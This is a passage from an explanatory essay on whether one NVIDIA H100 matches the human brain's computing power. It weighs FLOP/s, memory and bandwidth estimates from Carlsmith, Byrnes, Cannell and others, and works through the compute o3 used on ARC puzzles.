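He then allows 1 FLOP per spike, the bottom of Carlsmith's range of 1 to 100. One of his reasons is a model in which a dendrite does little more than simple logic. In Byrnes's simplified version, ten neighbouring synapses must receive spikes at once to set off a response (an AND), and any one such cluster is enough (an OR). A computer could do that with less than one FLOP per spike. Byrnes suspects that real dendrites also do other things, so he treats the model as suggestive.

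The result is 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. Byrnes would divide it by perhaps another 100, because a program could run the brain's learning methods directly instead of simulating neurons that run them. He admits to giving this number "without justification", but his conclusion hardly depends on it. He settles on 10^14 as a very conservative upper limit, close to the 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s of an RTX 4090. The factor of 100 is a margin in case the earlier steps are too optimistic, and would be just enough if each spike actually took 100 FLOP.

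The speeds given for the RTX 4090 and the H100, which differ by a factor of twelve, are for different kinds of arithmetic. The RTX 4090's 8.3 × 10^13 is for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 SXM reaches only 6.7 × 10^13. The H100's 10^15 is for its special matrix units. The RTX 4090 also has matrix units, which are faster than its ordinary arithmetic. Byrnes's result therefore depends mainly on a lower estimate for the brain, and on that estimate an H100 at its peak would equal 10 to 100 brains.

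### The calculator and the game console

Byrnes defends the factor of 100 with an analogy. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few clock cycles. It can also simulate, transistor by transistor, a pocket calculator's chip multiplying the same numbers. The simulation has to track thousands of transistors and wires from moment to moment, so it takes orders of magnitude longer to produce the same answer.

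In 2025 he added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. An emulator lets one machine run another's software. A programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful emulator of the console struggled to make it run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which had a thousand times the console's clock speed. Less faithful emulators had run the same games in the 1990s on 25-megahertz PCs, with special fixes for some games. Another program simulated every transistor of very old games, and in 2011 the fastest PC available could not run its simulation of even *Pong*, from 1972, at normal speed.

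Super Nintendo emulators that aimed for a perfect copy needed a PC with 120 times the clock speed that less detailed emulators needed, close to Byrnes's factor of 100. But even the less detailed emulators needed a PC about eight times faster than the console.

The analogy also assumes that the estimate starts from a detailed simulation, like a transistor-by-transistor model of a calculator. But one FLOP per spike already reduces a synapse, with all its chemistry, to adding one number to a total. That figure already includes much of the saving that the calculator illustrates, so dividing it by 100 may count the saving twice.

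Emulator developers also knew what the console was supposed to do and could check whether a game still played properly. Nobody knows which parts of a neuron's behaviour correspond to the game and which to the console's wiring. Someone who understood the brain's methods could plausibly save a lot of computation, as these examples suggest, but we can't use them to estimate how much.

### Objections to the lower estimate

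Jacob Cannell, who has written at length on AI and the brain, objected in the comments that a graphics chip can't save time by skipping inactive synapses. At any moment most synapses are inactive, and most pairs of neurons have no connection. A chip reaches its peak speed only on full blocks of numbers, where multiplying by zero takes as long as multiplying by any other number. Cannell estimated that a dense version of the brain would need ten times as many connections, most of them zero, all updated 100 times a second. With 10^14 real synapses, that comes to 10^17 FLOP/s, or 100 H100s at peak. The objection would also weaken Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, which likewise leaves out idle synapses.

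Another commenter, an engineer who works on chips for running AI models, multiplied 68 billion neurons by 1,000 connections and 1,000 updates a second. The total of 6.8 × 10^16 came to 17 H100s at their sparse 8-bit speed. David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, argued for 1,000 FLOP per second per synapse, which again gives 10^17 for the whole brain.

Byrnes replied that these calculations assume copying the brain's parts one by one, which a good program would not do. For example, the cortex contains groups of about 100 closely linked neurons, and a programmer who knew what such a group does might write it as a single unit. Neurons are also so slow that the brain may need many of them for something a chip can do in a few steps. This is a fair reply to the claim that a program *must* use 10^17 FLOP/s, but it doesn't establish that 10^14 is enough, because nobody has written the program.

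Byrnes also compared the brain with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. He assumed that about 10% of the cortex does the kind of work GPT-3 does. At 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole cortex, that part would use 3 × 10^12 FLOP in the 0.3 seconds he allowed for one thought. He estimated that one forward and backward pass through GPT-3, as in training, takes 3 × 10^11 FLOP, so GPT-3 appeared to need a tenth as many operations per thought. Cannell's estimate for GPT-3 was about 8 × 10^11 FLOP, which seems more accurate, since the usual 2 FLOP per parameter already gives 3.5 × 10^11 for the forward pass alone. Cannell also thought the brain's rate might be ten times lower. Within those uncertainties, the brain and GPT-3 are about equally efficient, if one thought really corresponds to one pass through GPT-3.

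Byrnes listed the ways in which he could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. He thought the most likely was that researchers would miss some principle that makes the brain computationally efficient and compensate with brute force. He ranked "unknown unknowns" second and an error in his reasoning about memory third. He thought it less likely that people would find a needlessly complicated method and fail to notice for years that only one small part of it is needed. He also listed Cannell's argument that training such an AI would take about 1,000 graphics chips because of memory, not speed.

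Byrnes's June 2024 corrections concern memory. He raised his limit on the information an adult brain stores from 10 to 100 gigabytes, and conceded that he had confused the information stored with the capacity needed to learn it. He did not change his estimate of operations or either probability.

### Thinking speed and clock speed

Erdil used the equality for a different purpose, to respond to the argument that AI must think millions of times faster than humans. Some people conclude this because the clock in a GPU, the type of chip an H100 is, ticks about a billion times a second, while synapses typically fire 1 to 100 times a second. Erdil replied that a GPU does nothing useful in a single tick.

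On an A100, the H100's predecessor, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 clock cycles. One large enough to use the chip well takes about 100 microseconds. A typical language model might do 200 of these for each token, and each needs the result of the one before. That makes 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second for any one user. Serving many users at the same time raises the total number of tokens per second but doesn't speed up any single answer.

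The limit of 50 depends on using the chip efficiently. At 4.5 microseconds per step, the same 200 steps would take less than a millisecond, and a user could get about 1,100 tokens a second if the rest of the system kept up. But most of the chip's arithmetic capacity would be unused.

Erdil proposed comparing FLOP/s instead. He estimated that a leading language model of 2024 needed 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP per token. A machine with the brain's 10^15 FLOP/s could therefore run the model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second, far more than the 50 a user received. He concluded that, by this measure, the models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, although they could handle far more tasks in parallel.

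One commenter answered that whenever AI can do a task, it does it far faster than a person. Erdil granted that a model writing 50 tokens per second produces perhaps 20 words per second, while a person typing quickly produces one. But a twentyfold lead is tiny compared with a computer's lead in arithmetic, which he put at a factor of 10^10 or more. He added that a smaller model writes faster but worse, so speed alone is a poor measure of thinking. He cited the chess programs of 1997 as an example of AI that was good but slow. On an ordinary PC, they needed orders of magnitude more time per move to play at the level of the best humans.

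Another commenter argued that special hardware could remove the delays. Giving each of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters its own multiplying circuit would take about 300,000 times as much silicon as one H100, and the model might then run a million times faster than a brain. Erdil called this speculative. A single chip with 10^15 such circuits would cover about two square kilometres, and even signals moving at the speed of light could not cross it fast enough for it to cycle a million times faster than the brain. The commenter proposed spreading the circuits over thousands of smaller chips, which would not need a single clock but would still be enormously expensive.

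Erdil's conclusion relies on treating the brain's capacity as if it could run a language model. A brain can't, and nobody produces 1,000 words a second by thinking. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, it either uses far more computation per word than a language model or spends most of its computation on other things, such as seeing and moving. So even if an H100 and a brain had exactly the same speed, that would not show that they do the same amount of thinking.

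### Much lower and much higher figures

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has made the most extreme claim about how little computing power human-level intelligence needs. In a conversation that Byrnes quotes, he said a superintelligence could probably run "human-equivalent human-speed general intelligence on a 286", a processor that Intel introduced in 1982. He thought human programmers might manage it on a 1995 home computer after perhaps a hundred or a thousand years of work. Byrnes knew of no written argument for either claim.

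Critics of the 286 claim point to vision. A video of 640 by 480 pixels at 30 frames a second contains about 9 million pixels each second. Three operations on each would take about 28 million operations a second, and a typical 286 ran at around 10 million clock cycles a second. This is a strong objection to the idea that a 286 could see as people do, but a weaker one to the idea that it could have general intelligence, which blind people have. Byrnes thought the processor's 16-megabyte memory limit was a further problem, since a mind needs to know a lot about the world.

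A more modest observation by Christiano also suggests that small machines might be very capable. A chess program needs a "brain" much smaller than an insect's to beat every human, though people once assumed that chess used the full power of the human mind. Byrnes found this plausible, since a chess network has under 50 million parameters and a honeybee has about a billion synapses. But a chess program runs its network on many positions for each move, so the gap in computation is smaller than the gap in size. Christiano thought science makes better use of the brain than chess does, but was unsure how much better.

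Forecasters have typically estimated that matching human intelligence takes far more than one H100. In 2019 the physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?*, asked users of the prediction website Metaculus how much computing power it would take to replicate human intelligence at roughly human speed. When Byrnes wrote, the median of 108 forecasters was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or 300 H100s. By about September 2024 it had fallen to 1.6 × 10^17, and the most recent figure from Metaculus' *What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability* (2019) is 9.9 × 10^16, with 127 forecasters. The 2024 forecasts varied widely. The middle half ran from 6.8 × 10^14 to 4.3 × 10^19, a range that only just includes the one-chip figure of 10^15.

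Byrnes considered the original median at least 3,000 times too high. He suspected that some forecasters expected no important improvements in software. Aguirre had argued that evolution probably brought neurons within a factor of about a hundred of the Landauer minimum. Byrnes answered that a nerve fibre spends energy along its whole length to carry a signal, which involves no computation. Carlsmith's figures also count against Aguirre's argument, since they imply that a single spike uses at least ten billion times the minimum energy for one bit.

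*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a still higher range, 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s. This range matches 86 billion neurons that each need 1,000 to 10,000 operations per spike and fire 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, the fastest rate physically possible. Real neurons average about one spike a second or less. At one spike a second, the same method would give roughly 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s, at or below Carlsmith's central figure.

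| Source | FLOP/s | H100s at dense 16-bit peak | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 10^13 to 10^14 | 0.01 to 0.1 | Enough with very good software |
| Carlsmith | 10^15 | 1 | Probably enough with the right software |
| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 10^16 | 10 | A unit of measurement |
| *GATE* | 3 × 10^16 | 30 | Running AI that can do the hardest tasks |
| Metaculus, latest median | 10^17 | 100 | A forecast of what human-level AI will need |
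| *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* | 9 × 10^16 to 2 × 10^18 | 90 to 1,700 | Every neuron firing at its maximum rate |

### Capacity without software

The main objection to drawing conclusions from the equality is that fast enough hardware may exist for decades before anyone finds the software for human-level AI. This has arguably happened once. Moravec predicted that computers would reach his estimate of the brain's power around 2010. According to Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, they did so in 2008, and human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky argues that its arrival depends on the computing power available, what people know about intelligence, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec could extrapolate only the computing power available. Carlsmith estimates the computing power needed, but only for someone who already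 has the right software.

Simulations of the worm *C. elegans* face the same problem on a smaller scale. Researchers lack data, although an ordinary PC can easily handle the simulations, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025). OpenWorm, a project that began in 2011, can reproduce only basic movement, without the rest of the worm's behaviour, such as learning. A 2024 model includes 136 of the worm's 302 neurons and imitates its zigzag crawl. Neural networks trained on recordings from 284 worms can predict the animals' brain activity about 20 steps ahead. Predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from an estimated 8,400 worms.

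The worm shows how hard it is to copy a nervous system, but developers can also train a new system without copying one, which Open Philanthropy gives as part of the answer to the software objection. Training uses computation and data to produce software that nobody would know how to write by hand. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for instance, learned Go by playing about 5 million games. Because training means running a system many times, knowing roughly how much computation it takes to run the system helps to estimate how much it takes to train it. The amount of training needed would still have to be estimated separately, because it can't be derived from the comparison between the chip and the brain.

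Byrnes assumes that someone has found the software and asks what it would run on. His answer could be right even if the search takes a century, which makes it difficult to test. A successful program on one card would prove him right, but the lack of one wouldn't prove him wrong. He thinks the search is manageable because, in his view, human intelligence depends on a limited amount of innate design, such as how the brain's networks connect and how fast they learn, and a small team could work that out by trial and error. Others believe that evolution built in far more, as if the brain had already trained for millions of lifetimes. If they are right, engineers will probably have to use less efficient programs for a long time, and one H100 may not be enough to run them.

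## Whether one H100 has enough memory and bandwidth

A chip that does arithmetic as fast as a brain may still be unable to run a mind, because it also has to store what the mind knows and retrieve it quickly enough. A brain stores information and computes in the same place, since each synapse holds its strength in its own structure and applies it when a spike arrives. An H100 keeps a model's numbers in separate memory and has to move each one to an arithmetic unit before using it. Engineers call the limit this puts on speed the von Neumann bottleneck, after John von Neumann, the mathematician who described a computer of this design in 1945.

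An H100 can perform about 300 operations at 16-bit precision in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory. A program that performs fewer operations on each byte leaves arithmetic units idle. Byrnes quotes Cannell, who notes that older processors performed close to one operation per byte fetched. Chip makers accept the imbalance because separate memory is much cheaper.

### Storing and fetching the synapses

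If each of the brain's 10^14 synapses takes one byte to store, storing them all takes 100 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so this would take 1,250 H100s. With Carlsmith's higher count of 10^15 synapses, it would take 12,500.

One byte per synapse stores only the strength of the connection. A program that stores only the synapses that exist also has to record which neuron each one leads to. Identifying one of 10^11 neurons takes a 37-bit address, or about 5 bytes, which raises the total to 600 terabytes, the memory of 7,500 H100s. If most connections are local, shorter addresses would be enough.

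The chip engineer who calculated that 17 H100s could match the brain's arithmetic came to a similar conclusion about memory. He raised the count to 48 because real programs run below peak speed, but those chips would hold only about 5% of the 68 terabytes he assumed the synapses would need. His final estimate was 960 A100s. They would cost about $24 million, or perhaps $50 million with the rest of the equipment, which an AI company could easily afford.

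Cannell's objection about sparse connections, which led to an estimate of 10^17 FLOP/s, or 100 H100s, applies to a program that processes every possible connection, including the missing ones. A program could instead fetch only the synapses that receive a spike, but Cannell argued that memory bandwidth would then limit it. A GPU is fast when it multiplies one large block of numbers by another, because it uses each number many times. Simulating a single brain involves only one set of signals at a time, so the chip uses each synapse's strength only once after fetching it. At one byte per operation, 10^14 operations a second require 10^14 bytes a second, the bandwidth of 100 RTX 4090s or 30 H100s.

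The two objections describe different programs, so a programmer could choose the one that needs less hardware. The figure of 30 H100s depends on the number of spikes. Byrnes's preferred inputs imply 10^13 spikes at synapses each second, which would take three H100s, while Carlsmith's highest count of 10^15 would take 300. The true numbers would be higher because GPUs read memory in blocks, so fetching scattered bytes would waste much of their bandwidth. Even so, storage is the tighter limit. The 1,250 H100s needed to hold 100 terabytes can together fetch 4 × 10^15 bytes a second, about 40 times what Cannell's program needs.

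One of the earlier estimates of the brain's computing power uses a benchmark that mostly tests how fast a computer can move data. It measures traversed edges per second (TEPS), where an edge is a link in a network. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* puts the brain at 18 to 640 trillion TEPS, based on 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes a second. The fastest supercomputer on this benchmark in November 2014, Sequoia, reached 23 trillion TEPS, near the bottom of that range.

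If an H100 has to read 5 bytes to follow a link, its bandwidth limits it to about 0.7 trillion links a second, and matching the range estimated for the brain would take roughly 30 to 1,000 H100s. This fits Cannell's estimate but does not confirm it, because both estimates start from the number of synapses and their firing rate. The benchmark's largest network has 2 × 10^12 points with about 32 links each, whereas the brain has 10^11 neurons with several thousand synapses each. AI Impacts expected this difference to matter little, since the time needed depends mainly on the number of links.

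### Emulating a human brain

Copying a brain in more detail takes much more memory. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the main hardware limits on simulating a mammal's brain are now memory capacity and the connections between chips, not processing power. The more detailed of its two human-brain scenarios divides each neuron into five parts and updates 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second. This takes 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, nearly all for synapses. The work is too irregular for the H100's matrix units, so the relevant speed is the chip's 67 trillion FLOP/s for ordinary arithmetic.

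The number of H100s required depends on whether the program updates every synapse at every step or only those that receive a spike. The table assumes 16 bytes per synapse. The right-hand column also assumes that each synapse receives one spike a second and takes 100 FLOP to update.

| What limits the emulation | H100s, updating every synapse | H100s, updating after a spike |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 210,000 | 5,000 |
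| Bandwidth to read the synapses | 8 million | 800 |
| Memory to hold the synapses | 34,000 | 34,000 |

Skipping idle synapses saves much arithmetic and bandwidth but no storage, because a synapse takes up the same space whether or not it is active, so memory becomes the main limit. At $2 an hour per chip, 34,000 H100s would cost $68,000 an hour. The scenario also leaves out long-term learning, which would require storing more data about each synapse.

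The chips would also have to exchange spikes fast enough to stay synchronized. In 2024, a simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 GPUs ran roughly 120 times slower than a real brain.

Matching a brain's performance, which is all that Carlsmith asked about, might need far less memory.

### How much information a brain holds

Byrnes replied that an AI needs only the information a brain has learned, not a copy of its synapses. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he estimated the amount of that information by comparing the brain with GPT-3. The model's 175 billion parameters take up 700 gigabytes at 32 bits each, and he guessed they would compress to 100 gigabytes with little loss. He also guessed that GPT-3 holds 100 times as much information as any person about things like grammar, insects and celebrities, so a person's knowledge of this kind would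 take up about 1 gigabyte. He assumed that this knowledge occupies at least a tenth of the cortex, which gives 10 gigabytes for the whole cortex. As a check, he noted that storing 100 bits every second for 25 years also comes to 10 gigabytes.

The weakest step is the factor of 100, for which Byrnes offers no measurement. A commenter objected that he was assuming what he needed to show, because nobody knows whether a 2022 language model stores everything that human-level language requires. Byrnes asked what the extra information would be. He believed models for recognising speech, producing speech, analysing images and controlling robots could each fit into less than a gigabyte. His question is reasonable, but he had in mind models that did those tasks "at least decently", and human-level performance might take more memory.

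Ten gigabytes spread over 10^14 synapses is about a thousandth of a bit per synapse, which seems very wasteful. Byrnes suggested two reasons. First, the visual cortex has to learn to detect edges separately for each small patch of the visual field, while a program can store one edge detector and use it everywhere. Second, synapses compute as well as store information, so a fact used in 1,000 calculations might need 1,000 synapses.

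The chip engineer answered that a computer would also need many copies of the edge detector, because it has to process all the patches at once. This objection seems weak, because image-recognition networks routinely store one copy of such a detector and apply it to every part of a picture.

A commenter raised a better objection by pointing to Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised 9,000 books, or 9 gigabytes of text at one megabyte per book. Byrnes thought the books would compress to about 3 gigabytes, but Peek had also memorised telephone directories, which compress less well. This objection was the main reason Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes. Peek's books alone would have fitted within the old limit, which makes much of the increase a safety margin.

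An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and an RTX 4090 has 24, so both have room for 10 gigabytes of information but not for the higher limit of 100 gigabytes. An AI of that size would need two H100s, or would have to keep some of its knowledge in a computer's slower storage.

It could do that if it seldom needed most of its knowledge. Byrnes thinks that most of what a person knows is "dormant" at any moment. Someone may look at a painting and not remember a similar drawing from their schooldays until a friend mentions it. If the brain searched all its memories several times a second, nobody would need such reminders.

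The example supports his view that an AI need not read its whole memory for every thought, which would reduce the bandwidth it needs. It's less clear that the AI could keep the rest in slower storage. A mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3 uses only a small share of its parameters for each token, but the next token may need different ones, so operators normally keep them all in fast memory. An AI that changed subject less often could load knowledge as needed. The engineer proposed something similar, with many specialised networks and a pause to load new ones when the task changes.

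Bandwidth looks like less of a problem. An RTX 4090 can read 10 gigabytes 100 times a second. Byrnes thought this was very likely enough for thinking at human speed, though he had no rigorous argument for it. Two H100s could read 100 gigabytes 67 times a second.

### Does compression cost too much computation?

Cannell accepted that the brain may hold much less than 10^14 bytes of information but denied that this makes the brain easier to run. In his view, a program that runs efficiently never uses storage efficiently. In his example, a neural network can store a computer model of a three-dimensional scene very compactly, but it has to use all its parameters to work out the colour of a single point. A tree-like index takes up much more space, but the program can find a point in a few steps. Cannell thinks the brain's language areas resemble the index, with many synapses but few active ones,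 while a language model resembles the compact network.

Byrnes replied that if the brain used its extra synapses to save computation, it should get more thinking out of each operation than GPT-3 does. He estimated that the brain gets less, while Cannell's figures imply that it gets about the same. Both results are evidence against a large saving in computation, though the comparison with GPT-3 is rough.

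Cannell's other explanation for the extra synapses was that a larger network can learn more from less data, and GPT-3 learned from hundreds of times as much language as a person hears or reads. Byrnes partly accepted this in his 2024 corrections, suggesting that the brain keeps track of a vast number of unlikely guesses about the world in case some turn out to be right. An AI would need that capacity while learning, but he guessed that this kind of learning involves less than 1% of spikes. The rest of the time, the AI could work from a much smaller summary of its beliefs.

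The trade-off matters less if the chip has computing power to spare. Reducing 100 terabytes of synaptic data to 100 gigabytes requires thousandfold compression. If matching the brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s, it already uses all of an H100's computing power, and any extra computation requires more chips. If Byrnes is right that 10^13 to 10^14 is enough, compression could multiply the computation by 10 to 100 before one H100 became too slow. Neither of them showed how much extra computation a thousandfold compression would take. Ordinary compression of language models, such as storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16, adds little computation but makes the models only a few times smaller.

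### One mind or thousands

The gap between memory and arithmetic matters much less when a chip runs many copies of the same model. Suppose a language model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each, which just fits on an H100. To write one token for one user, the chip takes 21 milliseconds to fetch the parameters and 0.07 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. For 100 users, it can fetch each parameter once and use it 100 times. The fetching still takes 21 milliseconds and the arithmetic now takes 7, so the chip produces 100 times as many tokens in about the same time. The arithmetic would take as long as the fetching only at about 300 users.

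Engineers call this batching. Each user's conversation also takes up memory, and in this example the model leaves only 10 gigabytes for all the conversations, so the chip might run out of space before it reached 300 users. Companies therefore spread large models over many chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* examines Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 newer NVIDIA chips. Each user adds a millisecond of computing time for reading a prompt of 8,000 tokens, but the rack has to move the model's 500 gigabytes of parameters however many users it serves.

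Recent measurements show how large the effect is. The industry group MLCommons tested NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 chips, in November 2026. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports the results:

| | 5 requests at once | 1,536 requests at once |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second, total | 804 | 48,929 |
| Tokens per second, per user | 161 | 32 |
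| Wait for the first token (nine in ten requests were faster) | 0.2 seconds | 9.2 seconds |

The system produced 61 times as much text with the larger batch, but each user received it at a fifth of the speed.

Copies of an AI mind could share hardware in the same way. A mind with 100 terabytes of parameters would need 1,250 H100s to store it. If each copy required 10^15 FLOP/s, those chips could perform enough arithmetic at peak speed for 1,250 copies. That averages one H100 per mind, although a single H100 could not run one. Byrnes's smaller AI would need two H100s to hold its 100 gigabytes, but at 10^14 FLOP/s per copy, those two chips could run up to 20 copies.

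Batching works only if the copies need the same parameters at the same time. Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s assumes that the program skips idle synapses, and different minds would have different synapses active. At 0.1 to 1 spike per second, on average at most about one copy in 1,250 would need a particular synapse in any given millisecond, so the copies would rarely share a fetch. Processing every synapse for every copy would restore the sharing but take far more arithmetic. Batching therefore suits minds built like today's language models better than brain-like ones.

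Running many copies of an AI on one chip is also harder if they keep learning while they work, which Byrnes considers essential for AGI. If each copy changes its own parameters, the chip has to fetch each copy's parameters separately. Developers might avoid this by storing one shared set of parameters plus a small set of changes for each copy, but that would limit how much each copy could learn on its own.

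### Measuring chips by more than FLOP/s

Epoch AI's H100-equivalents compare chips by arithmetic speed alone, a problem that also affects comparisons of a chip with a brain. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) describes the index as also covering memory and communication between chips. Its unit is a newer NVIDIA chip, the GB300.

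The choice of measure makes a noticeable difference. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold by the new index, while total 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power therefore became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents. That is a large change for one year, but much smaller than the thousandfold disagreement over how much memory a mind needs.

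How operators arrange their chips also matters. They can use some GPUs to read prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and others to write answers, which takes a lot of memory traffic. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that this gets more work out of the hardware without changing its peak FLOP/s or bandwidth.

Bandwidth is also a limited measure. In an example from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, the memory bandwidth of NVIDIA's B200 chip would allow about 3,000 tokens a second for a single user. In practice, GPUs fall far short of that because starting and coordinating each small step takes time. According to SemiAnalysis, memory bandwidth has grown two- to threefold with each chip generation, but the delay before requested data begins to arrive has not improved.

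## The compute needed to solve a puzzle at human speed

The estimates of arithmetic and memory concern what a chip might do with software that nobody has written. Today's models can be compared with people more directly, because both can work on the same puzzle. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many H100s a model needs to solve a puzzle as fast as a person, but a rough one takes only a few multiplications.

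A model uses 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, so its total is 2 × active parameters × tokens. To keep pace with a person, the chips have to do all of that in the time the person takes, at whatever share of their peak speed they achieve:

H100s needed = (2 × active parameters × tokens) ÷ (human seconds × 10^15 × utilisation)

The 10^15 in this formula is the H100's peak speed. Carlsmith's estimate for the brain is also 10^15, but the formula doesn't use it, so the answer holds even if he is wrong. His estimate matters only for comparing the computation the model uses with the computation the person uses, which is 10^15 FLOP/s times the number of seconds the person takes.

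### A one-minute puzzle

Suppose that a person solves a puzzle in one minute, and that a model with 100 billion active parameters solves it in 20,000 tokens. The model uses 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, or 4 × 10^15 FLOP in total. An H100 at 10% utilisation performs 10^14 FLOP a second, or 6 × 10^15 in a minute, so matching the person's speed takes two thirds of an H100.

The person's brain, at 10^15 FLOP/s, performs 6 × 10^16 FLOP in the same minute, 15 times as much as the model. The model would have to generate 300,000 tokens to use as much compute as the brain. One H100 can generate only 30,000 tokens in that minute, because it runs at a tenth of its peak speed.

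| Tokens | Model's FLOP | Time a brain takes to do as much | H100s needed to finish in a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10^14 | 0.1 seconds | 0.02 |
| 20,000 | 4 × 10^15 | 4 seconds | 0.7 |
| 30,000 | 6 × 10^15 | 6 seconds | 1 |
| 300,000 | 6 × 10^16 | 1 minute | 10 |
| 57 million | 1.1 × 10^19 | 3 hours | 1,900 |

The break-even point is as uncertain as the brain estimate. Over Carlsmith's full range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, it goes from 3,000 tokens to 30 million. The model in the example uses about seven times as much computation as the person at the low end of that range, and less than a thousandth as much at the high end.

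### Why enough FLOP can still be too slow

A model has to write its 20,000 tokens one after another, since each depends on the ones before it. To finish in a minute, it must write about 333 tokens a second. Erdil put the speed of a GPU that serves many users efficiently at about 50 tokens a second for each user. At that speed the puzzle takes almost seven minutes, even though the chip has more than enough FLOP.

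Speeding up a single chain of tokens takes more chips than the formula gives. At one byte per parameter, the chips have to fetch 100 gigabytes from memory for every token, or 33 terabytes a second at 333 tokens a second. That takes the full memory bandwidth of ten H100s, before any delay in coordinating them. At 10% utilisation, the ten chips have enough computing power to work on 15 puzzles at once, so the average would still be two thirds of an H100 per puzzle. But a single H100 working on one puzzle would miss the deadline.

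Software techniques such as speculative decoding can relax this limit somewhat. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those that match its own predictions. Running several attempts at the same puzzle in parallel raises the chance that one of them is right, but it doesn't make any of them finish sooner.

### OpenAI's o3 in 2024

The best-known puzzles for comparing people with models come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with up to 30 × 30 cells in ten colours. One hidden rule, such as filling in every enclosed shape, turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right.

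People find most of these puzzles manageable but not easy. *H-ARC* (2024) tested 1,700 people recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, about ten per puzzle. On average, they solved 64% of the harder "evaluation" puzzles. Language models did much worse for years, and in 2024 GPT-4o still solved only 5%.

In December 2024, OpenAI had a preview of its reasoning model o3 tested on 100 semi-private puzzles, which the organisers keep off the internet. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports results for two settings and is the source for the first five rows below. The last three rows assume 10% utilisation and 100 billion active parameters, since OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size.

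| | Smaller setting | Larger setting |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| FLOP per puzzle | 7 × 10^16 | 1.1 × 10^19 |
| H100s needed for the reported time | 9 | 140 |
| H100s needed to finish in one minute | 11 | 1,900 |

On Carlsmith's central estimate, o3 used about as much computation in the smaller setting as a brain does in 67 seconds. In the larger setting it used 170 times as much, equal to three hours of a brain's computation, but scored only 12 percentage points higher. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, calculated that o3 wrote about 43 million words per puzzle in the larger setting, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task*. That is roughly the length of the *Encyclopaedia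 Britannica*.

The reported times cast doubt on the assumption that the model has 100 billion active parameters. Each attempt averaged about 56,000 tokens in both settings. If the six attempts in the smaller setting ran in parallel, the model generated about 700 tokens a second in each, much faster than GPUs usually run a model of that size. Perhaps the model was smaller, or OpenAI used an unusually large number of chips, or each attempt consisted of parallel parts. A model a third of the assumed size would need a third as many H100s.

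The dollar figures are an even weaker guide to computation. OpenAI later released a different version of o3, so ARC Prize had to price the preview's tokens at other models' rates. In March 2025 it switched to the rate for o1-pro, an older model, and it now uses the $80 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for o3-pro. The $30,000 estimate in the Tom's Guide headline and the current $4,560 are for the same kind of run. At 10% utilisation, the larger setting would take about 32 hours on one H100, which costs $63 at $2 an hour.

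### A contest at human pace

The annual ARC Prize contest gives a nearly direct measure of the number of chips needed, because all contestants' programs run on the same small computer. Since 2025 the contest has used ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format. The computer has four NVIDIA L4s, cheaper chips that each have 24 gigabytes of memory and about an eighth of an H100's rated speed. A program has 12 hours, with no internet connection, to attempt 240 puzzles. Some puzzles have more than one test grid. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) puts the total at about 340 grids, which leaves an average of about 127 seconds for each.

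People take almost exactly this long. For *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), 407 people tried candidate puzzles, spending a median of 2.3 minutes (138 seconds) on each test grid they attempted and 2.2 minutes on the puzzles they solved. So the contest in effect tests whether half an H100 can solve these puzzles at human speed.

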